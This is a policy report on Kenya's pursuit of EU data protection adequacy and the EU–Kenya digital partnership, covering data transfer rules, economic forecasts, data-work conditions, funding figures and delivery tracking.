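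### Where Kenya's case is strongest and weakest

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the Act and the cases, not findings by the Commission. Kenya could make most of the improvements without amending the Act.

| Part of the test | Rating | Most useful improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies | Strong | Add trade union membership and political opinions to sensitive data |
| People's rights | Strong | Explain in guidance how Europeans can use them |
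| Independent regulator | Fairly strong | Amend the rules on removal, and meanwhile guarantee a budget for several years |
| Remedies | Mixed | Decide complaints within 90 days and give both sides a fair hearing |
| Onward transfers | Fairly weak | Issue binding rules for data from the EU |
| State access | Weak | Narrow "public interest" and set up independent oversight of interception |

Kenya's strongest argument for adequacy is that its courts are willing to rule against the government as well as companies, and that its Data Protection Act protects foreigners on the same terms as Kenyans. The Act's fines are low compared with the GDPR's, but they are unlikely to decide the outcome, since the regulator can also stop data processing and people can sue for damages.

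State access to data is the issue most likely to cause trouble, either with the Board now or in the EU courts later. When the EU recognised Japan's and South Korea's data protection as adequate, it attached statements from their governments explaining the limits on state access. A similar statement from Kenya could commit every ministry to a narrow reading of "public interest" and list the laws under which agencies may demand company records. It should also explain what a European could do about unlawful access. For secret interception, however, a statement would help only if Kenya could name an independent body that checks the agencies' records.

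## Transferring personal data before and after adequacy

Under an EU adequacy decision, European companies could send personal data to Kenya without the standard contractual clauses and the assessment of Kenyan law that they need today. They would still need a contract with the Kenyan recipient and good security. A Kenyan startup that trains a model on a European supercomputer would benefit from both the EU's and Kenya's decisions, because its data cross the border in both directions. The economic gain is uncertain. The ODPC has forecast up to 412,000 new jobs a year, but that figure includes the effects of domestic reform and of freer transfers to every country, not just the EU.

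### Data that need no adequacy decision

Weather records, crop prices, photographs of diseased leaves and anonymous statistics can move between Kenya and the EU without either adequacy decision, as long as nobody can link them to a person. A satellite image of a maize field usually isn't personal data, but it becomes personal data when the farmer's name is attached. In Kenya it may then also be sensitive data, because the Data Protection Act's list includes property details. Farming projects can often avoid the transfer rules, but speech projects rarely can because a voice can identify the speaker.

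Some movements of personal data are not "transfers" under the GDPR either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set out the test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). All three conditions must hold:

- The GDPR covers what the sender is doing with the data.
- The sender discloses the data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation.
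- The recipient is outside the EU.

A Polish employee who opens her company's database on a laptop in Nairobi is not making a transfer, because she is part of the company. An Italian who types his address into a Kenyan shop's website is not making one either, because he is handing over his own data. The rest of the GDPR may still apply in both cases. A transfer does occur when a support worker at a separate Kenyan firm views a German customer's record on a screen, even if the file never leaves a server in Munich.

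### An insurer's records in Nairobi

Suppose a German insurer hires a Nairobi outsourcing firm to handle claims by phone. The insurer is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the Nairobi firm is the "processor", which follows the insurer's instructions. The table lists their main tasks.

| Task | Today | After an EU decision on Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the data to what the agents need | Required | Required |
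| Sign standard contractual clauses | Required, unless the parties use another approved tool | Unnecessary |
| Assess Kenyan law and practice | Required | Unnecessary |
| Add safeguards to make up for gaps in Kenyan law | Required if the assessment finds gaps | Unnecessary |
| Sign a processor contract | Included in the clauses | Required separately |
| Tell customers where their data go | Required | Required |
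| Secure the data, report breaches, approve subcontractors | Required | Required |
| Comply with Kenya's Data Protection Act | Required | Required |

The clauses come in four versions, called modules, and Module 2 covers a controller that sends data to a processor. According to the European Commission's *New Standard Contractual Clauses*, the parties fill in annexes about the data, the purpose and the security measures. They may add protections but can't otherwise rewrite the text. The contract falls under an EU country's law, normally Germany's in this example. The insurer's customers can enforce many of the contract's terms in court even though they never signed it. European companies know the clauses well. In a 2019 survey that the Commission cites, 88% of respondents named them as their top method of sending data abroad.

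The assessment takes more thought because the insurer and the Nairobi firm must write down which Kenyan authorities could demand the records, under which laws, and what those authorities do in practice. They would also have to address the Act's broad "public interest" exemption and the reports of unsupervised access to phone records.

If they find a gap, the insurer could keep the files in Germany, let agents open one record at a time and block downloads. Encryption protects files in storage and on the way to Nairobi, but the agents have to read them, so it can't protect against an official who orders an agent to open one. If no safeguard is good enough, the insurer must not send the data.

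Adequacy would help most here, because the Commission would have assessed Kenyan law once for everyone. At present each of the Nairobi firm's European clients has to assess it separately, and a cautious client may reach a different conclusion from a relaxed one. Outsourcing managers told the ODPC's researchers that adequacy would simplify contracts and speed up negotiations with European clients, which is plausible.

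The saving on contracts is smaller, because the GDPR requires a contract with every processor, including those in the insurer's own country. Module 2 currently also serves as that contract. After adequacy, the parties would replace it with another set of clauses that the Commission provides free of charge. The client would still check the Kenyan firm's security and pass on many of its own duties by contract, so two Kenyan lawyers writing in Nation in 2023 were too optimistic in expecting adequacy to let Kenyan firms serve the EU with no additional GDPR compliance costs.

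A careful insurer would also keep the old clauses and provide that they take effect if the Court of Justice annuls the adequacy decision, as it did with Privacy Shield.

Neither the clauses nor adequacy would let the Nairobi firm use customers' calls to train its own AI product. Kassait raised this problem shortly before leaving office, in Capital FM's *Kassait warns Kenya is playing catch-up as foreign firms control digital infrastructure*. She asked of companies that feed personal data into AI tools, "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?"

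Sending the data back to Germany creates a problem under Kenyan law. The ODPC issued its final transfer guidance on 8 September 2026, and it also covers data that Kenyan organisations receive from abroad, according to ITWeb's *Kenya tightens cross border data transfer rules*. So when the Nairobi firm sends a completed claim file to Munich, this probably counts as exporting personal data from Kenya.

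A Kenyan adequacy decision on the EU would give the firm a general legal basis for returning files to the insurer. But the Act's consent rule for sensitive data would still apply, and an insurer's files include many details that Kenya counts as sensitive, such as health, marital status and the names of relatives. Read literally, the Act would require the firm to get a German customer's consent before returning her file to her own insurer. Parliament could fix this with a short amendment. Until then, the insurer could ask for consent when a customer makes a claim, or keep the files on a German server so that there is less to send back.

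### A speech startup and a European supercomputer

Suppose a startup in Kisumu has 200 hours of recorded Dholuo speech and has been given time on a supercomputer in Bologna. It wants to upload the recordings, train a speech recogniser and bring the results back to Kenya. This time the startup is the controller and the European computing centre is the processor.

Kenyan law governs transfers from Kenya to the EU. Legal 500's *Data Without Borders* (2026), an article for businesses on the final guidance, lists four possible grounds for a transfer: appropriate safeguards, an adequacy decision by the Data Commissioner, necessity, and the speaker's consent. Consent is a last resort for ordinary data. Since Kenya has not yet recognised the EU's data protection as adequate, the startup would probably rely on safeguards, and the guidance supplies Kenyan standard clauses for a controller and a processor.

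These clauses are optional, but Kenyan law governs them and the parties may not weaken them. Before relying on them, the startup and the centre must assess Italian law, including the risk that Italian authorities could get the recordings, just as the German insurer must assess Kenyan law. A computing centre that uses the same terms for all its users might refuse to sign a contract under Kenyan law, so the startup should ask before it accepts the computing hours.

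The startup must also record the date and time of the transfer, the recipient, the reason and the type of data. Legal 500 wrote that exporters must notify the ODPC of their transfers if it asks, but *Kenya’s ODPC Issues 2026 Cross-Border Transfer Guidance*, a blog post from Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, described notification as compulsory for everyone. An email to the ODPC would settle the matter.

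Getting consent may be the hardest part of transferring the recordings. The language someone speaks can suggest their ethnic origin, and people talking freely may mention an illness or a relative, so many of the recordings probably contain sensitive data. The startup would need each speaker's explicit consent to send these recordings abroad, even after Kenya recognises the EU. Asking at the time of recording takes almost no effort, but finding hundreds of speakers two years later may be impossible. An open licence on the recordings doesn't remove this requirement, because it covers copyright, not privacy.

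Once the recordings reach Bologna, the GDPR applies to the computing centre. The centre must keep them secure and use them only as the startup instructs, even if none of the speakers has ever been to Europe. Using a European processor does not by itself bring the startup under the GDPR, but offering the finished service to people in the EU would. One of the few ways for a Kenyan team to get EuroHPC time is to join a project led by a European partner. If that partner helps decide how to use the recordings, it becomes a controller, with all of a controller's duties.

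Sending the recordings back to Kisumu counts as a transfer, according to the EDPB, which used almost the same situation as an example. It is still a transfer if the startup downloads the files itself, because giving someone access is enough.

CEDPO (2022), a confederation of European data protection officers' associations, called this excessive when the EDPB consulted on a draft. It argued that a processor might have to refuse to return a client's own data if the assessment of the client's country was unfavourable. It also argued that returning the data adds no particular risk, since they would have stayed in that country if the client had not used the processor. The EDPB kept the rule. CEDPO was right about the risk when data simply go back to the client that sent them, but the EDPB's reading follows from the GDPR, which covers processors in the EU regardless of whose data they handle.

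In practice the burden is fairly light. Module 4 of the EU's clauses covers a processor that returns data to its controller, and the parties may choose Kenyan law to govern the contract. They have to assess Kenyan law only if the centre has combined the recordings with personal data that it collected in the EU. An EU adequacy decision on Kenya would make Module 4 unnecessary as well.

The startup could also avoid most of the return transfer by keeping the original recordings in Kisumu, having the centre delete its copy after training, and downloading only the model. Whether the model contains personal data depends on how it was built. In December 2024 the EDPB advised that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. A speech recogniser, which produces text, would probably meet this test more easily than a program that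 imitates voices.

The table shows which decision helps with each journey.

| Journey | Law on transfers | Main requirement today | What adequacy would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's records, Munich to Nairobi | GDPR | Module 2 and an assessment of Kenyan law | EU decision replaces both |
| Insurer's records, Nairobi to Munich | Kenya's Act | Kenyan safeguards, and consent for sensitive data | Kenyan decision replaces the safeguards only |
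| Speech recordings, Kisumu to Bologna | Kenya's Act | Kenyan safeguards, and consent for sensitive data | Kenyan decision replaces the safeguards only |
| Speech recordings, Bologna to Kisumu | GDPR | Module 4 | EU decision replaces it |

Kenyan startups can therefore use European computers before either side adopts an adequacy decision. The two decisions would save them some paperwork, but getting computing time is much harder than getting contractual clauses signed.

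### The ODPC's economic forecast

*Data Without Borders*, a study the ODPC published in January 2026, is the main source of figures on what Kenya might gain. It forecast 23,000 to 412,000 new jobs a year, GDP 1% to 5% higher, and $208 million to $395 million of extra trade. Germany's development ministry funded the study and the EU co-financed it, while the ODPC was negotiating with the EU at the time. The figures may still be right, but these ties are a reason to check them, and the study has no annex explaining its methods.

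The researchers, led by the consultancy Caribou, modelled two scenarios. In the first, Kenya only strengthens data protection at home. In the second, it also makes cross-border transfers easier. They compared both with estimates for Argentina, which has had an EU adequacy decision since 2003.

| Gain | Domestic reform only | Domestic reform and easier transfers | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1–2.5% | 2.5–5% | 1–4% |
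| Services trade | Up to 2% | Up to 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Output per worker | Up to 0.6% | Up to 1.3% | 0.58–1.3% |

The lower trade figure, $208 million, comes from domestic reform, which Kenya could carry out without the EU's approval. The value of easier transfers is the difference between the scenarios, about $187 million of trade and 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points of GDP. Even that is too much to credit to the EU decision, because the second scenario covers transfers to any country, and several interviewees were more interested in common rules for Africa.

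The GDP figures are also hard to reconcile with the others. GDP equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. The largest employment gain in the study's charts is 1.77%, and the largest gain in output per worker is 1.3%. Together these would raise GDP by about 3.1%, not 5%. Trade can explain little of the GDP gain, since $395 million is about 6% of the $6.2 billion at the top of the GDP range. The charts for tax revenue and foreign investment show identical percentages in all three cases, which looks like a copying error.

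Argentina provides less support than the table suggests. The study applied Argentina's percentage productivity gains to Kenya, so the match between the two countries confirms nothing. Argentina was also recovering from a severe financial crisis when it got its adequacy decision, and the study doesn't explain how it separated the effect of data rules from that of the recovery.

One interviewee estimated that a large Kenyan outsourcing firm with about 500 positions serving the American market could add another 500 by expanding to Europe. Each year, 46 firms would have to expand by that much to reach even the lowest jobs forecast.

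The ODPC's expectations have fallen a little since the talks began. The Data Commissioner predicted in the ODPC's *Kenya Set to Gain Economically from EU Adequacy Decision* (2024) that Kenyan goods as well as services would enter EU markets "with ease". Adequacy does not change tariffs or health inspections, so it would do almost nothing for tea or cut flowers. Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* named more likely beneficiaries: outsourcing, financial services, research and digital technology.

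### Independent estimates

Economists outside the negotiations have found smaller effects. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) compared trade between pairs of countries with and without adequacy and estimated that adequacy raised trade in digital services by roughly 6–14%, partly because countries with EU adequacy also traded more with one another.

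To illustrate, the ODPC's percentages imply that Kenya's services trade is worth about $10 billion a year, and the study puts digital services at about 15% of services exports. If the same share applies to imports, digital services trade is worth about $1.5 billion, and a gain of 6–14% on all of it would be $90–210 million. But adequacy would affect only trade with the EU and other countries it has recognised. If that is half the total, the gain falls to $45–105 million, which is still worthwhile but well below the ODPC's $187 million.

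Britain, which risked losing free data flows when it left the EU, provides a check from the opposite direction. McCann, Patel and Ruiz (2020), in *The Cost of Data Inadequacy*, estimated that without an adequacy decision British businesses would have to spend £1–1.6 billion on clauses and other compliance work. This is less than 0.1% of British GDP, far below the ODPC's 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but it leaves out lost trade, so the full cost would have been higher.

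The ODPC also cited Presidente and Frey for a "club effect" among countries with adequacy, but their article was mainly about the GDPR's costs to companies. They found that the GDPR had cut the profits of companies exposed to it by about 8% and their sales by about 2%, with small companies suffering most. Kenyan firms with European clients face such costs with or without adequacy.

India and the Philippines built large outsourcing industries without EU adequacy, so it isn't essential. Wages, English and reliable internet connections probably matter more. Adequacy might make the difference for a European client choosing between two similar countries, or for a small client that can't afford a lawyer to assess Kenyan law. *Towards Digital Partnerships* (Ruml, 2025), a study for a research programme funded by the German foreign ministry, recommended pilot projects between Germany and Kenyan outsourcing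 firms. Pilots that started before adequacy and continued after it would show how much time and money the decision saved.

### Economic policy under EU data rules

Some researchers doubt that Kenya should tie itself so closely to European rules. Genga (2026), in *AI-enhanced cross-border data flows and economic sovereignty in Kenya and South Africa*, questioned the common belief that adopting the EU's approach brings market access and investment, and looked for a way to balance that approach with national development goals. Kiiza, in a dissertation on Kenya and Uganda, applied the political scientist Stephen Gill's idea of "new constitutionalism", his term for international rules that put economic policy beyond the reach of elected governments.

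The worry about adequacy is that Kenya will come to depend on the EU's approval. Once thousands of Kenyan jobs rely on European data, no Kenyan government can easily risk losing it. The EU can change its law without consulting Kenya, and the Commission then decides whether Kenya still gives equivalent protection. A Kenyan government that wanted to relax the rules for local AI companies, or to make more companies keep data in Kenya, would first have to consider how the Commission would react.

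The case for adequacy is that Kenya has already made most of these choices. It adopted a law modelled on the GDPR in 2019, five years before the talks began, and its constitution also protects privacy. Kenyan outsourcing firms already accept EU terms in individual contracts, which they negotiate with less bargaining power than their government has. Kenya can also withdraw at any time, since adequacy is not a treaty.

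Adequacy would also not stop Kenya from regulating foreign companies. In March 2026 the ODPC was working on rules to hold offshore AI providers accountable for breaches of personal data, according to Mwanaspoti's *Regulator now plans tighter data shields on offshore AI platforms*. If the EU asked for stricter protection, Kenya could apply the extra rules only to data from Europe, as Japan did.

This answer is good under current law, but less reassuring about the future. Withdrawal would cost more with every European contract. The most likely conflict is over Kenya's data localisation rules, which currently cover areas such as elections, identity systems, basic education and primary health care. Ruml listed such rules among the obstacles that bilateral agreements should address, so European negotiators may eventually ask Kenya to relax them, or at least not to extend them.

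Kassait's complaint suggests that Kenya's main weakness is its reliance on foreign infrastructure. If she is right, refusing adequacy would do little for Kenya's independence. Local engineers and computing capacity would do more, so the shared computing facility should matter more than adequacy to anyone worried about sovereignty.

### Pay and conditions in data work

If adequacy brings more European work to Nairobi, some of it will probably be data work, such as labelling images for AI developers and removing violent or abusive posts from social media. Much of this work involves personal data, since photographs show faces and posts have authors. Kenya's outsourcing industry also has its worst reputation in this kind of work.

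The best-known pay figures come from Billy Perrigo's January 2023 report in TIME on Kenyans who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. They worked for Sama, an American outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that this rate also covered its buildings, managers and benefits, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which is still less than a third of what OpenAI paid.

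The harm to health may be a worse problem than the pay. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that a Kenyan psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for Sama. The diagnoses were evidence in a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. People who join a lawsuit are not a random sample, so the figure doesn't measure how common the disorder is among moderators, but it shows that the work can seriously harm many people. In September 2024 a Kenyan appeal court had ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya.

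Kenya may tighten its rules for AI and outsourcing companies. Radio Generation's *data annotation news* described a proposal to make them meet Kenyan standards on safety, fair treatment and wellbeing. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer who has represented moderators, told the station that the problems go beyond individual companies to the whole system of outsourced AI work.

An adequacy decision would not improve these conditions, because it protects the people whose data is transferred, not the workers who handle it. More European demand could raise wages if firms had to compete for staff. But Kenya has about 800,000 new jobseekers a year, according to the ODPC's study, so employers will have little trouble finding people at current wages.

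European clients have more influence. They must sign a contract with a Kenyan processor anyway, and they could use it to set minimum pay, limit daily exposure to disturbing material and fund counselling that continues after a worker leaves. The terms should depend on the work, since a claims agent at an insurer's call centre needs less protection than a moderator who watches footage of killings. The EU and Kenya could publish model terms alongside the adequacy decisions, so that small Kenyan firms could point to them when a client asks for a lower price.

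## Paying for the agreement and checking delivery

The European Commission has announced €37 million for three digital projects in Kenya, but neither side has published a budget for the shared computing facility. President Ruto has cited a larger total of €102 million, which has no full public breakdown. Earlier EU projects in Kenya produced policy advice fairly quickly but infrastructure slowly. Signed contracts and usage figures will therefore be better evidence of progress than further announcements.

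### The June 2026 package

Virkkunen announced five sums when Ruto visited Brussels on 8 June. The amounts come from the Commission's press release on the visit.

| Purpose | Amount | Digital part |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Corridor, the trade route from Mombasa to Kisangani | €17 million | – |
| Turning refugee camps into integrated communities | €16 million | – |
| Aerial fibre | €15 million | €15 million |
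| Digital land registration | €12 million | €12 million |
| Digital Transformation Centre | €10 million | €10 million |
| Total | €70 million | €37 million |

Ruto gave a different figure the same day. People Daily's *Ruto in Belgium govt strikes Ksh15.3b deal in EU-Kenya digital partnership* (2026) reports that he welcomed €102 million in new investments under an "EU–Kenya Digital Partnership", plus EU support for extending the Blue-Raman submarine cable. TechTrendsKE's *Connectivity, Data and Trade Form the Core of Kenya's Latest EU Deal* (2026) also treats the €37 million for the cable as separate, but w.media counts it as part of the €102 million. The Commission's press release mentions neither the total nor the cable. Confusingly, the three digital projects also add up to €37 million.

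| | Cable inside the €102 million | Cable on top of it |
|---|---|---|
| Three digital projects | €37 million | €37 million |
| Cable | €37 million | €37 million |
| Unexplained | €28 million | €65 million |
| Total | €102 million | €139 million |

Ruto's wording fits the right-hand column better, but that column leaves nearly two thirds of the €102 million unexplained. Adding the corridor and refugee money would still leave €32 million unexplained. If the cable is counted as well, the sum is €107 million, which is €5 million over the total. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a list of projects, amounts and contract dates.

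Kenya can't count all the cable money as its own, because the extension would also serve Djibouti, Somalia and Tanzania. The €37 million would probably pay for only part of the cable. At an assumed $30,000 per kilometre, it would buy about 1,400 kilometres, less than half the length of the coastal route from Djibouti to Tanzania.

### Grants, loans and older money

The press release does not specify whether the five sums are grants or loans. Words such as "support" suggest grants, which Kenya would not have to repay. Ruto called the €102 million "investments", which could include loans.

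An earlier project shows why the difference matters. *EU international digital policy in action* (Teevan, Karaki and Pearson, 2026) reports that the German development bank KfW lent €28 million to digitalise Kenya's vocational colleges, while its French counterpart AFD granted €10 million and the EU granted €9.9 million. Nearly 60% of that European "investment" was therefore debt. KfW's loan also equals the €28 million gap in the left-hand column above. This may be a coincidence, but if the €102 million includes the loan, not all of it is new.

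Some of the June money may also have been part of existing plans. In January, Teevan and colleagues reported that the EU had already planned €44 million for further digital work in Kenya, including more support for the Digital Transformation Centre. The Centre's €10 million is probably part of that sum. The fibre and land projects would also fit within it, though the study does not link them to it.

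The Commission has promised several times to connect schools. A package it launched in 2023 included grants for this, and in both June and November 2026 it announced fibre for about 3,000 schools and other sites. If the €15 million had to pay for all of them, each site would get only about €5,000. iAfrica's *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* (2026) reported that the money should come from the "Team Europe investment pipeline", so development banks may add loans. Funders are still preparing the projects in a pipeline, and some never reach a contract.

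### No budget for shared computing

None of the June sums is for a computing facility, and iAfrica found no funding for one in November. The closest is the €10 million for the Digital Transformation Centre, whose remit includes AI but which mainly advises the government and supports local businesses. Buying and running the 64-chip facility in the earlier example would cost about €6.1 million over four years, more than 60% of the Centre's new money. Officials should not present this money as funding for computing unless the Centre's contract says so.

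Italy's September pledge for AI infrastructure in Africa is also separate.

### Who could pay for the facility

Besides ordinary grants, Global Gateway has two main tools, both part of the European Fund for Sustainable Development Plus (EFSD+). Blending combines an EU grant with a development bank's loan, which makes the loan cheaper or less risky. With a guarantee, the EU promises to cover part of an investor's losses.

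The table's entries are inferences from how these funders have behaved in Kenya. None of them has made an offer for the facility.

| Funder | Likely contribution | What it would want | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, through Global Gateway | A grant | An experienced agency to manage it, suppliers the EU trusts, and reports on results | Running costs continue after the grant ends |
| An EU member state | Hours on its own supercomputer | A visible role for its computing centre | A later government may stop |
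| Development banks that lend to governments, such as the EIB, AFD and KfW | A loan, perhaps with an EU grant | A promise of repayment from Kenya's treasury | More public debt for a service that earns little |
| Development finance institutions that back companies, such as Finnfund and Proparco | A loan to the operator, or a stake in it | Paying customers and a return | Free access brings in no revenue |
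| A private data-centre company | Its own chips and building | A guaranteed buyer | Someone must pay for unused hours |

The European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lender, is set up to finance much larger projects than a purchase of 64 chips. A small grant would be simpler. The grant's manager could buy GPU-hours from a company in Nairobi, in stages and only as teams used them. Kenya would not have to borrow, and the company would bear the risk that its chips became outdated.

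Cassava could bid for such a contract if it opens its Nairobi site. Teevan and colleagues listed a $90 million equity investment in the company among the operations under an EFSD+ guarantee. This link to EU funding is a good reason to hold an open competition. In *Opinion 07/2026* (2026), the European Court of Auditors warned that awarding EU money directly to companies could undermine competition and equal treatment, and called for a limit on the amounts.

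That opinion concerned the EU's proposed external budget for 2028–2034, which might have to pay most of the facility's running costs if planning takes another year. The Commission has proposed €200.3 billion, including €60.5 billion for sub-Saharan Africa. The auditors noted that this money would be easier to move between regions and purposes, which helps in a crisis but makes funding less predictable for partner countries. The total may also shrink, since Germany was demanding deep cuts to the EU budget in November, according to taz's *Europäische Union*. A facility that opens with a three-year grant should therefore plan how to fund itself after the grant ends.

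### What earlier promises produced

The table follows several projects from announcement to use. Its main sources are the 2026 announcements and work by Teevan and colleagues, written before the Digital Dialogue began.

| Project | Money or contract | Built or operating | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Transformation Centre (2023) | EU, Germany and Estonia, later France | Yes | Helped draft Kenya's data governance policy and its roadmap for digital public infrastructure |
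| DigiKen innovation hubs | EU support | 15 hubs selected | Targets of 4,500 direct and 20,000 indirect jobs by 2027 |
| Digital vocational training (2023) | €47.9 million in loans and grants | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fibre to about 3,000 sites | €15 million announced | No sign yet | None |
| Blue-Raman extension | €37 million reported | No | None |

The Centre also gave the ODPC technical help while the office was setting up, so the EU can fairly claim some credit for the progress on adequacy. The Digital Dialogue began in March 2026, soon after Teevan and colleagues recommended one in January.

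The record on finance is much weaker. The researchers found no blending operation in Kenya's digital sector up to December 2024. At the time of their study, the EIB had approved no digital loans to the Kenyan state. Only one operation under the EU's main digital guarantee focused on Kenya alone, a $4 million loan to Poa Internet, which sells cheap broadband in poorly served areas. A more general guarantee covered a $5 million loan to Apollo Agriculture, which uses machine learning to judge whether farmers without a credit history can repay. Both loans are useful, but together they are worth less than a tenth of the €102 million.

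Several causes had little to do with Kenya. European development banks had rarely financed digital projects, and most could not use the EU's guarantees until 2024. Large cables also take years to plan. In January officials were still consulting on whether the Blue-Raman extension was feasible, so the June announcement was progress even without a contract.

Kenya's debts also made lending to its government harder, although successful bond sales in 2024 and 2025 have eased the problem. Much of Kenya's network uses equipment from Chinese suppliers that the EU does not trust, and European funders struggle to finance extensions without supporting those suppliers. The computing facility could face the same problem, because China's Eximbank lent about $181 million for the Konza data centre and smart city, and Huawei carried out the project. European funders might therefore refuse to put chips at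 Konza, the site that Kenya's government controls most directly.

On joint ownership, Teevan and colleagues praised the EU for building the relationship gradually and responding to Kenyan requests, but argued that it must follow an agenda that Kenya sets. They also found that Europeans in Kenya treated Team Europe and Global Gateway as separate programmes, although Brussels presents them as one. They wrote that Global Gateway "still appears to be an empty shell". If European officials disagree about which programme a project belongs to, Kenyan officials are unlikely to know whom to hold responsible for it.

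### What the auditors have found

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, has not audited Global Gateway as a whole, and none of the 73 reports and reviews in its *2026+ Work Programme* is on that subject. For 2027, it plans an audit of EU spending on AI and supercomputing, and another of how well joint undertakings such as EuroHPC attract money from partners. Both focus on what the EU gets for its money, so they may not examine access for Kenyans.

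A narrower audit came out on 23 November 2026, the day the Digital Dialogue opened in Brussels. It covered development money that the Commission spends through other organisations, €16.5 billion of the €29.7 billion contracted since 2021. About €6 billion of this went through member states' agencies and development banks, according to ABC Color's *Tribunal de Cuentas UE detecta en la Comisión falta de control* (2026). The auditors concluded that the Commission relies too heavily on these partners' own reports and has no overall picture of what the money achieves.

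The Commission checks a partner's internal systems before letting it manage EU money. But PressCop24's *Luxemburg* (2026) reports that auditors found errors in the Commission's records on eight of the twelve organisations they examined. The auditors did not allege fraud, and the Commission accepted their recommendations.

The auditors studied projects in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda, not Kenya. Still, the findings are relevant because agencies such as Germany's GIZ carry out much of the EU's digital work in Kenya. The Commission may have only the Digital Transformation Centre's own account of what the Centre's €10 million achieved.

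Earlier audits found similar weaknesses. European Court of Auditors (2024) criticised the Commission's evaluation of the EFSD+ guarantees for containing little information on whether investments would have gone ahead without EU help ("additionality"). An audit of the EU's main aid fund found that its country programmes lacked common indicators of progress, according to The Brussels Times' *EU auditors*.

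These gaps make the headline figure for Global Gateway hard to interpret. By October 2025, Team Europe had "mobilised" over €306 billion in four years and beaten its 2027 target, according to the European Commission's *Daily News* (2025). Mobilised money has not necessarily been spent, and the total doesn't show how much would have been invested without Global Gateway.

Guarantees may also help established companies more than new ones. Global Trade Review's *EU’s trade aid for least developed countries “unlikely” to hit goal* reported that banks in an EU-backed scheme in Malawi lent only to large clients they already knew, although the scheme was supposed to help small farmers and firms. Kenya has a stronger financial sector, but a guarantee for a data-centre company would not give startups any computing time unless the contract reserved hours for them.

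### What each side wants

The EU wants customers as well as partners, and its "tech business offer" combines policy advice, public finance and products from European companies. The EU promoted the offer at the Nairobi forum in March 2026, where more than 100 officials, investors and company representatives met, according to Capital FM's *EU, Kenya launch Digital Dialogue to boost tech cooperation* (2026).

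The Commission held a similar event on AI in Brussels on 21 May. Officials from Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Tanzania discussed joint investment with European digital companies and public lenders, according to CADE's *EU and African officials discuss joint AI investment and infrastructure cooperation* (2026). Kenya may therefore compete with other African countries for the same European money and computing time.

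Network equipment is an obvious commercial interest. Sweden and Finland, the home countries of Ericsson and Nokia, helped the EU draft a plan to promote "secure and trusted" networks in Kenya. Excluding Huawei would help these two companies, its main European rivals, though the security concerns about Chinese equipment may be sincere. Aid and procurement rules limit how far development banks can favour European companies directly, so the criteria for trusted suppliers matter a lot.

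Europe also wants to trade more in services, which its 2024 trade agreement with Kenya does not cover. The French outsourcing company Teleperformance started in Kenya in 2021 with 1,400 employees and has announced an expansion that might add 4,000 to 5,000 jobs. Other companies told Teevan and colleagues that bureaucracy, corruption, work permits and a shortage of specialists put them off. Adequacy would not solve any of these problems.

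KBC (2026) reported that Korir Sing'oei, Kenya's principal secretary for foreign affairs, asked EU ambassadors for cheap loans and blended finance that would not worsen African countries' debts, and for "measurable outcomes" from earlier summit promises. Biometric Update reported that Tanui, who led Kenya's delegation in November, spoke of turning commitments into investment, connectivity, business partnerships and digital jobs.

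Kenya also avoids relying on any single power. Huawei has worked there since 1998 and agreed in 2022 to lay 43,000 kilometres of fibre, about 14 times the 3,000 kilometres that Musoba reported for the European project. Google and Microsoft are large investors or would-be investors, G42 of Abu Dhabi was Microsoft's partner at Olkaria, and India has shared its experience of digital public infrastructure under a 2023 memorandum. With several possible partners, Kenyan officials can ask each for better terms. But equipment from different suppliers has to work together, and a European condition against Chinese suppliers could force Kenya to choose between them or build some things twice.

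### The charge of dependence

Critics worry that such partnerships leave Kenya using technology that others own. Kassait made a version of this complaint when she left office, and some academics have raised similar doubts about adopting European data rules. With AI, critics fear that Kenyans would supply recordings, farm data and users, while foreign companies and governments kept the chips and the most valuable skills.

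Officials answer that cooperation will help Kenya escape this position. According to KBC, Isaboke, the principal secretary for broadcasting, wants Kenya to be more than a consumer of technology and argued that European expertise would help it make its own decisions on 5G and AI. Virkkunen promised results for businesses and citizens on both sides. Teevan and colleagues added that depending on one supplier is risky for both Europe and Kenya, so both gain from having more partners.

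Having more partners protects Kenya only if it can replace one with another. A service that needs American chips, a Chinese-built data centre and free computing time in Italy could stop if it lost any one of them. Kenya would be in a stronger position if its own engineers ran the systems, its teams owned their models, and its contracts let users move to another provider. The critics' charge is fair for now, because the EU and Kenya have not published terms on any of these points for the AI projects.

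### A checklist for delivery

When Morocco launched its own Digital Dialogue with the EU, the two sides signed an administrative arrangement on AI. Four European supercomputing centres also signed a letter of intent with Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, according to The Brussels Times' *EU–Morocco alliance grows with new digital dialogue on AI, infrastructure*. The letter does not guarantee any computing time, and the university is an easier partner because it already hosts Africa's most powerful supercomputer. But the letter names the institutions responsible, which the EU and Kenya have not done.

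Teevan and colleagues recommended a monitoring system for the EU's digital work in Kenya, and cited experts who said an effective one could cost up to 10% of a programme's budget. Ten percent of €102 million is about €10 million, as much as the new money for the Digital Transformation Centre. Officials could start with a public table that they update before each Dialogue. The study's proposed system would measure progress towards the EU's objectives, so Kenya should add its own objectives.

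| Promise | First firm sign | Evidence of delivery | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Factory partnerships | An agreement that names a Factory, a Kenyan partner and a number of GPU-hours | Hours that teams in Kenya have used | No Factory or partner named |
| Shared computing facility | A named operator and a signed financing agreement | A first call for users, then hours delivered | Under exploration, with no budget |
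| AI talent partnership | A call for applicants that states the number of places | Where participants work two years later | Under exploration |
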